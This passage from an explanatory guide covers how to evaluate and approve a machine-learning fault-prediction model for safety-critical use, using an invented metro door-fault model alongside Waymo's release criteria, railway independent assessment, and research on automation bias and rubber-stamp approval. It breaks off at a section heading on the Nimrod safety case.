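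Some remedies are only partial. Shamim and colleagues found that carelessly splitting overlapping stretches of sensor data between training and testing could inflate accuracy from 20–60% to 99.9%. To keep near-copies apart, they cut each recording into separate blocks and assign each whole block to either training or testing. But all the blocks in their bearing data come from a single test run, so the model is still trained and tested on the same equipment, which would not satisfy Vieira and colleagues.

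A result from a real metro is harder to judge. In *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance*, García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues (2025) report 99.62% accuracy on data from the compressed-air units of Porto's metro trains. They drew their test from 606,424 one-second records that cover only three failures. They also labelled the two hours before each failure as "failure", so that the model would have to give advance warning. But those hours make up less than a tenth of the "failure" records, and the rest come from after the failure had begun.

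Their test also gives the model the correct label after each prediction so that it can keep learning. On a live train, nobody could supply that label in time. If the air unit is going to fail at noon, nobody knows at ten o'clock that the correct label is "failure". This is a normal way to compare algorithms on streaming data, and García-Méndez and colleagues describe it openly, but reviewers at a metro would still not know whether the model could warn them before the next failure.

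### How much a test with 55 faults can show

The invented metro's main test covers 75 trains for a year, or 27,375 train-days. At one fault per 500 train-days, it contains about 55 faults. The model finds 44 of them, so its measured recall is 80%. With so few faults, luck could easily have moved that figure by several points. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

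Here p is the measured recall (0.80), n is the number of faults (55), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 68% to 88%. If the metro repeated the test many times with different faults, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true recall.

The model might therefore miss anywhere from 26 to 70 of the whole fleet's 219 faults a year. If the metro's plan needs a recall of at least 75%, this test hasn't shown that the model is good enough. A test with four times as many faults and the same recall would narrow the interval to about 74–85%.

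The false-alarm rate is much more certain than the recall because healthy train-days are common. If the model raised 273 false alarms on 27,320 healthy train-days, its rate is 1.0%, with an interval of about 0.9% to 1.1%. A file that lists only "recall 80%, false alarms 1%" omits this difference in certainty.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the formula treats the 55 faults as independent. If one bad motor caused three of them, the test provides less information than 55 independent faults would. Vieira and colleagues had the same problem in one dataset, where up to 240 test segments came from 24 recordings. Reviewers should ask how many separate faults, doors and trains a score is based on. With three failures, as in Porto, a model that caught every one would have a recall interval of about 44% to 100%.

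### Comparison with present practice

The model caught 44 of the 55 faults that occurred despite the invented metro's monthly inspections. But the metro might get much the same benefit from a simple rule, such as raising an alarm when a door closed 10% more slowly yesterday than its average for the month. The project team should test that rule on the same trains, adjusting it to give the same number of false alarms as the model.

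Suppose the rule finds 38 faults. The model misses three of these but finds nine others. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to three about 15% of the time. The model is probably better, but reviewers might reasonably prefer a rule that every technician can understand.

A team can make its model look good by comparing it with a weak baseline. Beating Porto's fixed alarm thresholds would not prove much, because according to Veloso and Gama they usually miss air-unit failures. Even when the model detects a fault, the train will still fail that day if a technician inspects the door and can't find anything wrong, so the file should include an estimate of how many of the 44 faults an inspection would have prevented.

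### Results by train type and season

An average can conceal a group of trains on which the model hardly works. Here are the same 55 invented faults, divided in two ways:

| Group | Faults | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older trains | 35 | 32 | 91% | 78–97% |
| Newer trains | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| December to February | 15 | 9 | 60% | 36–80% |
| Rest of the year | 40 | 35 | 88% | 74–95% |

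The overall recall of 80% is not accurate for either type of train. The reviewers could approve the model for the older trains and wait for more evidence on the newer ones.

Vieira and colleagues found a similar gap with real bearings. When they set their model to catch 90% of each kind of fault, it wrongly flagged 6.5% to 9.1% of the other signals for three kinds, but 46% for faults in the cage, the part that holds the balls in place.

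Dividing the results creates small groups, which can produce odd figures by chance. If the metro examined twenty groups, one or two would probably look bad even if the model worked equally well on all of them. The metro should choose the groups before the test, for reasons a door engineer would recognise, such as different motors or the effect of cold on grease.

### Models with equal scores can behave differently

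Two models can learn different patterns and still get the same test score, so engineers cannot use the test to choose between them. This is called underspecification.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates underspecification with a simple epidemic model. Early infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives the same growth rate, 0.2, as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2, so data from the first weeks fit both equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population would be infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

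Large neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than this, so they can fit the same data in far more ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary starting point for the computer's random choices. Their accuracy on the ordinary test was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on the ordinary test was a very poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

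*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines comparisons between medical-imaging methods. In its calculations, with an underspecification strength of 0.01, a difference of about 1% between methods is very likely to lead to a false claim that one is better, however large the test set. This matters to a buyer choosing between two suppliers on a narrow margin, because a larger test set reduces sampling error but doesn't remove the variation between one training run and the next.

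*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a paper on prostate cancer, treats underspecification as a reason to look beyond test performance. It lists the three stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues described, all of which would suit the invented metro. Its engineers could compare results for different groups of trains. They could test the model under conditions missing from the training data, such as readings from a new type of sensor. Or they could change one detail of a record and see whether the prediction responds sensibly. Changing the train's number should make no difference, but making the door close more slowly should usually raise the predicted risk.

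The metro should also train the door model five or ten times with different random seeds. If the versions all have about 80% recall but make different predictions on cold mornings, the model's behavior on those mornings depends partly on chance, and the reviewers need more winter data. They should record exactly which version they approve, because rerunning the training program could produce a model that behaves differently.

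### Calibration

Many fault models give each train a score that looks like a probability. Such a model is well calibrated if, for example, faults occur on about 20% of the train-days it scores at 20%. Calibration matters a great deal if the metro plans to withdraw any train with a risk above 30%, but little if it only wants to inspect the three highest-scoring trains each night, because that depends only on how the trains rank.

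A well-calibrated model can still be useless. Faults occur on one train-day in 500, so a model that gave every train a 0.2% chance of a fault every day would be perfectly calibrated on average, but technicians couldn't use it to decide which trains to inspect.

Training methods can distort the scores. Because faults are rare, engineers often add copies or artificial examples of them to the training data, as Shamim and colleagues did with their rarer classes. If half of the invented model's training examples were faults, an uncorrected score of 50% would mean that a train had an average risk of a fault, which is one in 500, and anyone who took the score literally would withdraw the train unnecessarily.

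Calibration can also get worse when the equipment changes. D'Amour and colleagues compared two models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and differ only in their random seed. Their calibration was nearly identical for the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different for a fifth type outside that data. The invented metro should therefore check calibration separately for each type of train, although 20 faults on the newer trains are enough for only a rough check.

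### When inputs are missing

Sensors fail and radio links drop out, so reviewers need to know what the model does with incomplete data. Some software fills each gap with an average value. That could be a bad choice for a model that predicts door failures, because average readings look like those of a healthy door. A failing door computer might stop sending data just before the door fails, and the filled-in readings would then hide the fault.

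The test can also hide the problem. Suppose five of the invented metro's 55 faults occurred on days with no readings, so the model could not raise an alarm. If the engineers left those days out as "unusable", they could report that the model found 44 of 50 faults, or 88%. But the other five faults would still have delayed passengers, so the correct figure for the metro is 44 of 55, or 80%.

The engineers can test how the model handles missing data by taking complete records and removing one sensor, then a whole train, then several hours of data. They should also try a sensor that keeps repeating its last value, which is harder to notice than a gap. Below some minimum amount of data, the model should output "no prediction" instead of "no alarm", and staff need to know the difference.

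### Hazard analysis

Test scores describe the model's predictions, but people can also come to harm when the predictions are right. A hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to its possible causes. For example, a model might correctly flag a train for inspection, but an error in the depot's software might send the technician to a different train. The extra inspections might also leave less time for brake checks.

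The most common weakness of a hazard analysis is that it can cover only the hazards its team thought of. A team can truthfully report that it has dealt with 100% of the hazards on its list, however short the list is. Reviewers should see who drew up the list and whether depot technicians took part. It also helps to check that the list covers each door incident from the past few years.

### Trials with the staff who will use the output

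A technician who finds nothing wrong at six inspections in a row may look less carefully at the seventh. A trial could measure this by giving technicians a mixture of healthy and faulty doors, with and without the model's alarms, and recording how many faults they find and how long they take. The mixture has to be realistic, because technicians will take the alarms more seriously if half of them are correct than if only one in seven is, as in the depot.

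*Human factors principles for the design and operation of artificial intelligence* (Leach, McCulloch and Arnes, 2026) gives British railways some general guidance. It sets out seven principles for AI in rail, based on expert interviews and a review of 187 papers, mainly from the car, healthcare and aviation industries. One is "calibrated trust", meaning that staff neither rely too much on a system nor ignore it when it is useful. Another is that people must keep their own skills as the technology improves. The principles have yet to be applied to practical cases in the industry, so they are more useful for planning a trial than as a substitute for one.

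*Optimising human/AI performance by integrating human factors* (Leach, 2026) says that staff find it harder to picture how an AI system works than how a fixed automatic system works, because the AI system's behaviour is less predictable. A trial can test whether technicians understand the model by showing them several predictions, including some made with missing data, and asking what they would do next. Asking whether they like the model won't reveal whether they understand it.

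### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It connects the separate items in the file to the decision. For the invented metro, the main claim would be that adding inspections on the model's advice does not make the doors or any other part of the train less safe. That depends on smaller claims, for example that ordinary inspections will continue and that technicians have time for the extra work. The test results support neither of these, so the metro would need a maintenance schedule and a staffing plan. A reviewer who found that the night shift was already short-staffed could reject the argument without looking at the model.

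Writing down a safety argument makes its gaps easier to find, but a long, orderly document can also make a weak argument look strong. The people who built a system tend to look for evidence in its favour. To counter this, Waymo has a separate team write its safety case and another internal reviewer check it for bias. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement and the evidence Waymo considers before releasing a new version of its driving system.

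### Waymo's twelve readiness criteria

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company's summary of the same work, explains that Waymo applies twelve criteria before major changes such as safety-relevant software updates, new service areas or new vehicles. They fall fairly naturally into four groups:

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Crash risk | Collision avoidance testing | Responses when other road users create a conflict |
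| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity |
| | High severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Conduct on the road | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles |
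| Engineering checks | System safety | Hazard analyses and the safeguards that follow from them |
| | Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system meets its written requirements |
| Handling of problems | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| | Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks on time |
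| | Field safety | Ability to detect new dangers and suspend service |

The first six are mainly performance criteria, which concern how well the vehicle drives. The others are mainly process criteria, which concern whether people have done the necessary work thoroughly. Favarò and colleagues give system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety as examples of process criteria. Cybersecurity and bug handling seem to belong with them, since both depend largely on finding and dealing with problems.

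An operator needs both types of evidence. A company could complete every planned analysis and still have a car that brakes too late. It could also predict few crashes because its simulations left out a danger that a careful hazard analysis would have found.

For collision avoidance, Waymo compares its system with a benchmark for driver behaviour. One such benchmark represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop, a more demanding standard than a distracted or drunk driver. Waymo groups the scenarios and sets a minimum score for each group. To predict the crash rate, it combines collisions and near-collisions from testing and past service with simulations of how events could have turned out differently. It then compares the predicted rate with a human crash rate, adjusted to make the comparison fair.

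"Impeded progress" is included even though a stationary car can seem like the safest outcome. Waymo treats improper stops near fast roads as a safety matter and estimates how much they contribute to crashes. The invented metro has a similar, smaller problem if false alarms keep healthy trains in the depot and passengers crowd onto the rest.

Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results. Senior staff consider them together and judge the residual risk, the risk that remains with all planned safeguards in place. No criterion formally outranks the others, although Favarò and colleagues say a single event has been enough to block a release. Staff set or reconfirm the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

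Favarò and colleagues don't publish those targets. They argue that the industry and its regulators should first agree on what to measure and then on minimum standards. That order is reasonable, but for now an outsider can see what Waymo measures and can't tell how good a result has to be. A company could use the same twelve headings with very low targets and produce a similar-looking file. Favarò and colleagues all work for Waymo, so the paper is the company's own account of its practice.

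The paper describes its criteria as "not intended to be sufficient" on their own, because each depends on staff, tools and procedures that it doesn't cover. A small transit agency that copied the list would get useful questions, but not the ability to answer them. For a door-fault model, the agency could drop the traffic rules and keep the division between performance and process criteria. Its reviewers would then ask for recall on each type of train and proof that someone had checked the repair records and would monitor the model after release.

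### What only live use can show

Waymo treats its pre-release results as predictions and later compares them with what happens on the road. The invented metro will have to do the same, because some of the evidence about its door model does not exist yet. The model's test used records that had days to reach the database, but at 1 a.m. some of the previous evening's readings may still be on the trains. Technicians who check every alarm carefully during a two-week trial may stop doing so after six months. Next year's door motors may come from another factory. Some dangerous failures are too rare to appear in any test the metro could afford.

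The model will also change the records that the metro uses to judge it. When a technician replaces a worn part after an alarm, nobody can know whether the door would have failed that day. If the model predicted every door failure and technicians prevented each one, the fault records would contain no door failures, and every alarm would look false.

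## Organising the review and reaching a decision

Even the best evidence file for the invented metro's door-fault model will leave some questions open, and the reviewers will have to decide anyway. The engineers who spent a year on the model and the manager who promised the savings will want to see it used, and they may honestly settle the open questions in its favour. The metro therefore needs to agree in advance what counts as good enough, who judges it, and what happens when the judges disagree.

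### Fixing the criteria before the test

If nobody has said what recall the metro needs, a test result of 80% will probably seem like enough. So suppose the invented metro wrote down its main criterion before the test. The simple rule based on slow-closing doors had found about 70% of faults in older data, and the metro didn't want to maintain a model that might do no better. It required the whole 95% interval for recall to lie above 75% for each type of train.

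The team could work out what this required without running the model, by counting the faults in the test records, which had 35 on older trains and 20 on newer ones. By the Wilson formula, the model would have to find at least 32 of the 35 and 19 of the 20. The target for the newer trains is severe, and the right time to dispute it or collect more records was before the results came in.

The model then found 32 faults on the older trains, just enough to pass, and 12 on the newer ones, where it clearly failed. If the metro had waited until after the test to choose its criterion, someone might well have suggested an overall recall of 75%, which the model would have met by finding 44 of the fleet's 55 faults.

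A metro may have good reason to change a criterion later, for example if the test exposes a new hazard. The decision-maker should then approve the change in writing and keep the result under the old criterion in the record. Waymo usually introduces new criteria gradually, according to Favarò and colleagues. Reviewers at first use them only for information, and some later become part of the formal review. This gives staff time to learn what a normal result looks like before a release depends on the new criterion.

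### Who holds each role

| Role | In the invented metro | Who must not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Leader of the project team | Any reviewer, or the decision-maker |
| Technical reviewers | A data specialist from another department and a door engineer | Anyone who worked on the model or answers to the applicant's manager |
| Operational reviewers | The night-shift supervisor and a depot technician | Anyone with a bonus or target that depends on the model's savings |
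| Decision-maker | The director of operations | The project's leader or sponsor |
| Record keeper | A member of the safety department | Anyone on the project team |

In the invented metro, the director of operations decides because she has the power to stop the model and is accountable for what happens to passengers. The Office of Rail and Road's *Guiding Principles for Great British Railways' (GBR) Health and Safety Management System* (2026) call for competent people with the necessary authority to take safety-critical decisions, and for independent scrutiny and effective escalation. Escalation matters because the director also wants to run trains cheaply. She can refuse a model that every reviewer supports, but she can't approve one over an unresolved safety objection, which must go to the chief executive in writing.

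A review is independent only if the reviewers are competent to do it and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer, according to the safety engineer Philip Koopman in *Independence and Safety*. Separate job titles don't guarantee this. Koopman imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, has a bonus that depends on launching a robotaxi on time and will fire anyone who refuses to sign. Less obvious pressures include a friendship with the designer and share options that become worthless if the launch is late.

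A review can fail just as easily when its members lack the necessary expertise. Koopman gives the example of a review board whose members know operations well but machine learning only slightly, so an expert can tell them a story they find nothing wrong with. The members need to cover all the necessary skills between them, which is why the metro pairs a data specialist with a door engineer.

A small agency may not have a different person for each role in the table. One experienced engineer could reasonably review both the model and its effect on the depot. The applicant should never be a reviewer, though, so an agency with only one data specialist will have to borrow or hire another. Koopman points out that a consultant who both helps a company prepare for an assessment and carries it out loses independence.

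### From submission to record

The applicant submits the evidence file, the exact version of the model, and a separate request for each proposed use. If anything is missing, the record keeper sends the file back before the reviewers spend time on it.

The technical reviewers then judge whether the results are believable and meet the criteria. They should rerun the main test themselves, because a data leak is easier to find in the records than in the team's description of them.

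Meanwhile, the operational reviewers work out how much work the alarms would add each night. The model would raise about 3.5 alarms a night on average across the invented metro's 300 trains. Suppose, though, that it raised six on 75 trains on the coldest night in the test. At that rate, the full fleet would have 24 alarms. At ten minutes each, they would occupy one technician for four hours, the entire time between the 1 a.m. list and the first departure. A night supervisor would probably ask about the worst night's workload, which recall and precision don't measure.

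Any reviewer can object in writing, and the applicant has to answer in writing. The reviewer then records whether the answer resolves the objection. This is slower than discussing it, but an objection raised only in a meeting may be left out of the minutes. Koopman suggests that outsiders ask about any independent review whether the company records a "no", and whether a "no" blocks the release or is only advice that senior managers can ignore.

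The director decides on each use separately and signs the record. The record contains the model version, the criteria and the date the metro set them, the results, the objections with their answers, the reasons for the decision, any conditions, and the date on which approval expires. If a door traps someone two years later, an investigator should be able to tell from the record what the reviewers knew. The record also matters when a change seems minor. The Office of Rail and Road expects Great British Railways to keep evidence of how it applied the significance criteria even to changes it judged not significant.

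### Waymo's three tiers

Waymo divides this work among three tiers of staff, according to Favarò and colleagues. In the lowest tier, every method in the safety review has an owner, such as the person responsible for collision-avoidance testing. Owners recommend targets for their methods, write a report on each proposed release and present it to the other tiers. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and the release.

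A method owner can therefore propose a target and later report whether the software met it. This is practical because the owner knows the method best, but the Board then has to examine the targets as critically as the results. Certified safety experts lead the separate team that writes Waymo's safety case. The team's main job is to document and challenge the review process, and the method owners check its draft for mistakes.

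Approval at Waymo also covers how a release goes into service. The Board can exclude conditions it is less confident about, such as dense fog, and can set how quickly cars receive the software. It can also limit the fleet's total mileage and decide how to divide the miles among cities.

A mileage limit works because the expected number of crashes is the crash rate multiplied by the distance driven. Suppose a release might cause as many as 0.1 serious crashes per million miles. With a limit of two million miles, the expected number is at most 0.2, and the company can find out whether the true rate is lower before it drives further. The limit protects the public as a whole much better than it protects a particular pedestrian in front of one of the cars, because it doesn't make any single mile safer.

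Favarò and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, don't say who sits on the Safety Board, whether any member comes from outside the company, or what happens when members disagree. By Koopman's definition, a board of senior staff would not be independent if its members stood to lose a lot of money from a delayed release.

### What outside auditors examined at Waymo

TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, has audited parts of Waymo's safety work. Waymo (2024) announced a review of its programme for dealing with police, firefighters and other emergency responders. Waymo (2025) reported audits of two more programmes. For the safety-case programme, TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies and interviewed staff to see whether they followed them. For remote assistance, in which staff give a car extra information in unusual situations, TÜV SÜD examined training and practice and spent several days on site.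 It concluded that both programmes followed industry best practice.

Waymo's announcement mentions no test of the driving software and no examination of any individual release decision, which is a large omission when judging whether Waymo's approvals are sound. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) asks more broadly for proof that the company's actual service has passed a safety-case audit by qualified independent auditors.

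In *Assessing a Safety Case*, Waymo researchers Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues score separately whether a company has specified a process and whether its staff have applied it. TÜV SÜD seems to have looked at both. Schnelle and colleagues describe their method as a starting point that is "not conclusive on its own".

The standards behind the audits came partly from Waymo's own industry. Waymo joined the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) in January 2023, and the consortium published its best practice for remote assistance that November, according to AVSC announcements. It published its best practice for assessing safety cases on 14 October 2025 (AVSC, 2025), only weeks before Waymo announced that it had passed. Companies that run driverless cars are an obvious source of expertise, and TÜV SÜD also applied an international standard, ISO 15026-2, to the safety-case programme. Still,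 Waymo's announcement lists no weaknesses that the auditors found, so an outsider can't tell how demanding the audits were.

There is better independent evidence about the cars than about the approvals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, as Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports. The result is encouraging, but it covers only collisions of the kind police would normally attend, and leaves out cars that illegally pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. It also averages over many software versions, so it can't show whether the Safety Board was right about any one of them. The comparison depends on Waymo volunteering its driverless mileage, which other companies don't do, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

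### Independent assessors on Britain's railways

Outside scrutiny is more regular on Britain's mainline railway, where anyone proposing a significant change must appoint an assessment body. The body, an accredited or officially recognised organisation or sometimes an individual, checks how the proposer managed the risk. The Office of Rail and Road lists what the body looks for, including a clear definition of the system, a hazard list that appears complete, properly chosen methods for accepting each risk, and proof that the safety measures are in place.

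The assessor may check a sample, or follow one item all the way through. For example, the invented metro plans to cancel monthly door inspections when the model raises no alarm. An assessor could pick the hazard "a worn rubber edge fails to detect a hand", find the safety measure that controls it, and then ask for the maintenance schedule. If the edges were checked only at the monthly inspection, the assessor would find that cancelling it left the hazard uncontrolled. The Office of Rail and Road recommends involving assessors from the beginning of a project, when they can watch the hazard list develop and perhaps observe tests. They must not become so involved that they are assessing their own ideas.

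The proposing railway chooses the assessor, who may be one of its own employees. If so, the railway has to show that the assessor has different line management, took no part in developing the safety measures, and is free from undue commercial influence. The regulator suggests that a railway may need outside help when a project is complex or requires unfamiliar analytical skills. For many railways, a first machine-learning model would probably meet both conditions.

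The regulator's guidance doesn't specify who pays the assessor. In practice the proposer usually will, through a contract or a salary, but it must have checked that the assessor is under no financial pressure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes some supposedly external assessments in which the AI developer not only paid the assessor but also chose them, set the scope, and may have been able to stop the publication of bad results.

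*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A metro operator could do some of this cheaply by having its safety department, rather than the project team, hire the assessor. The fee could be fixed in advance and not depend on the conclusion.

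The assessor's report covers how the railway handles risk. It does not certify that a model is accurate or determine whether the railway should make the change. A proposer who disagrees with the report may go ahead after recording clear reasons, and remains responsible for safety either way. If the change also needs official authorisation to enter service, the regulator sees the report and any disagreement. A model that only analyses data from trains already in service probably wouldn't need this authorisation.

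UL 4600, a comparable standard for self-driving cars, also allows an employee to be the independent assessor. Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, in Mobility Engineering, quotes him as saying that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

### An outside board or a colleague close to the work

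An operator also has to decide how independent its own reviewers should be from the project team. Many organisations send software changes to a change advisory board, a committee that reviews and authorises them. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, argues for review by a colleague instead. In its surveys, it found no evidence that formal approval from outside the team is associated with fewer failed changes.

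Regulations often require separation of duties, meaning nobody may approve a change they wrote. DORA points out that approval by another engineer on the team can meet this requirement, as long as the team's software records it. That engineer knows the system and can often answer the same day, whereas board members may not understand what a change will do. Slow approval also encourages teams to save up changes. If the invented metro's board met every three months, the team might submit a new model, a new sensor feed and a new depot screen together. If false alarms then doubled, it would be hard to tell which of the three was responsible.

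A close colleague usually has the same manager and the same deadline as the author. Koopman summarises the levels of reviewer independence in ISO 26262, a car-industry safety standard. The lowest levels, the only ones a teammate satisfies, require just that the reviewer be a different person from the author. Higher levels require a reviewer from outside the team, and the highest requires one from outside the department. A teammate may also check the code perfectly without learning about operational problems, such as a shortage of staff on the night shift.

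DORA and Koopman are both wary of reviewers who don't understand what they are reviewing. They disagree mostly because they have different kinds of failure in mind. A company can often restore yesterday's version of its website within minutes, and few people will have been harmed. If a metro skips door inspections for six months, it will still have hundreds of unchecked doors when it restores the old policy.

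It therefore makes sense to choose the reviewer according to the possible harm. In the invented metro, a colleague can approve a clearer layout for the depot screen, while a new use of the model gets the full review. DORA itself warns against treating all changes equally and recommends identifying high-risk ones early for extra scrutiny. It would also keep the board to coordinate teams and make business decisions, such as how much risk to accept for an earlier release.

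### The decision on the door-fault model

Suppose the invented metro's project team asks to use the model on all 300 trains, both to add overnight inspections and to cancel monthly ones. The reviewers raise four objections.

| Objection | Applicant's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Data specialist: the model found only 12 of 20 faults on newer trains | More records will be available next year | Newer trains excluded |
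| Data specialist: it found only 9 of 15 faults in winter | Monthly inspections will catch some of what it misses | Settled for adding inspections, open for cancelling them |
| Night supervisor: a very cold night could bring 24 alarms | Begin with 30 trains, which would have two or three on such a night | Settled for 30 trains |
| Technician: the model can't detect worn rubber edges | None | Open for cancelling inspections |

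The director approves the model as advice on 30 named older trains for six months, on these conditions:

1. All ordinary door inspections continue at their present intervals.
2. An alarm sends a technician to the train but does not keep the train in the depot. Only a defect that the technician finds can do that, under the existing rules.
3. The depot screen shows "no prediction" when data are missing, and staff do not treat this as a healthy result.
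4. Technicians record what they find after every alarm, including when they find nothing.
5. If the alarms would take more than an hour in one night, the supervisor may leave the rest and records which trains were left.
6. The night supervisor may suspend the alarms at any time without asking the project team.
7. Nobody changes the model, its alarm level or its data feed without new approval.
8. Approval ends after six months unless the director renews it.

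At the fleet's average rates, the 30 trains will have about 63 alarms in that time, requiring ten or eleven hours of extra inspections. They will also have only about 11 disabling faults. Even if the model flagged nine of them, the 95% interval for its recall would run from about 52% to 95%. A repair made after an alarm can also hide whether the door would have failed. The director is therefore approving the trial to learn whether the data arrive by 1 a.m. and whether technicians find the alarms useful. To get better evidence on recall, the metro will also record the model's predictions for the other 270 trains without acting on them.

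She refuses to let the model cancel inspections on any train, including the 30. Her recorded reasons are that the model has no information about the rubber edges, that its recall is unknown for developing faults that technicians now repair early, and that the file lacks the independent assessor's report that the metro's own rules require for a significant change. The team may apply again when it has a separate plan for inspecting the edges, results from a period in which the model ran alongside every monthly inspection, and the assessor's report. Monthly inspections will continue on all 300 trains while the model runs over the next six months, so that period can provide the results, but the team will still need the plan for the edges and the assessor's report.

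## Recognising and preventing rubber-stamp approval

Rubber-stamp approval is approval given without a review that could have led to refusal. A model approved this way may well be good, but a bad one would have been approved too. The invented metro's director could refuse to let the door-fault model cancel inspections because her reviewers had read the evidence and she had the power to say no. A few years and many applications later, the same people might be signing files they had barely opened. The signed record would look the same in both cases, so an operator needs to know what causes rubber-stamping and how to test for it.

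### Too many submissions

When submissions increase and the number of reviewers doesn't, reviewers must either keep people waiting or spend less time on each submission. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked this at a software company over 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews first. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had about doubled.

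| Share of pull requests that received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Almost all of the lost human reviews had included written comments. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The steady rate of commenting suggests that reviewers have a fixed amount of attention to give. A silent approval isn't always careless, though, since a correct ten-line change may need no comment.

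The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Some of the lost reviews may never have caught much. But the reversal rate doesn't include defects that nobody has noticed yet, and the study covered only one company and had no random assignment.

An operator can calculate its review capacity in advance. Suppose each of the invented metro's technical reviewers has eight hours a week for reviews, 50 weeks a year, and a proper review takes each of them 12 hours. They can then review 33 files a year. If project teams submit 66, each reviewer has only about six hours per file, unless the metro delays some files or sends minor changes to a colleague for approval.

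### A launch date already announced

Reviewers find it much harder to refuse a model after the chief executive has announced its launch than a month earlier, even though the evidence is the same.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described schedule pressure in its 2003 report on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver counting down to the date. In October 2002, foam broke off a shuttle's fuel tank and struck one of its boosters. NASA kept flying without solving the problem. Three months later, foam struck Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died when the shuttle broke up on its return. The board thought the date might have subtly influenced how managers handled both foam strikes.

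That is a careful judgement about one case, and nobody can rerun the decisions without the deadline to see what would have changed. Still, the metro can easily guard against deadline pressure by announcing a date only after the director has decided, or by planning the launch so that the old procedure continues if she refuses.

### Deference to automated results

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) tested it with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had only the instruments, and others also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments showed clearly, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

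Experts also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience helped, but even they misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong.

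Neither experiment involved an approval gate, but a similar situation arises when an automatic check puts a green tick beside "no data leakage" in an evidence file. The check may cover only duplicate records and miss a repair code that technicians entered after the fault. Reviewers who see the tick first may never look for the code. The metro could ask reviewers to write down their own findings before they open the automatic results.

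### Many signatures

An approval form with eight signatures may be no safer than one with two, because each signatory can assume that one of the other seven has checked the difficult part.

Bibb Latané and John Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) reports a classic experiment on shared responsibility. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. If students in groups of three had behaved like those who were alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Somebody did so in only 38%. There were just eight groups, so that figure is rough, but the gap is very large.

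In a later flight-simulator experiment that more closely resembles a review, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (*Automation Bias and Errors*, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automated aid had failed to report. Adding a second person who looks at the same screen in the same way may therefore achieve very little.

It helps to have each approver sign a different statement. The invented metro's data specialist could sign "I reran the main test and the model found 44 of 55 faults," and the night supervisor could sign "My shift has time for the alarms on 30 trains." Both would find it harder to sign these statements without doing the work than to sign a box marked "approved".

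### Relying on the developer's summary: the Nimrod safety case

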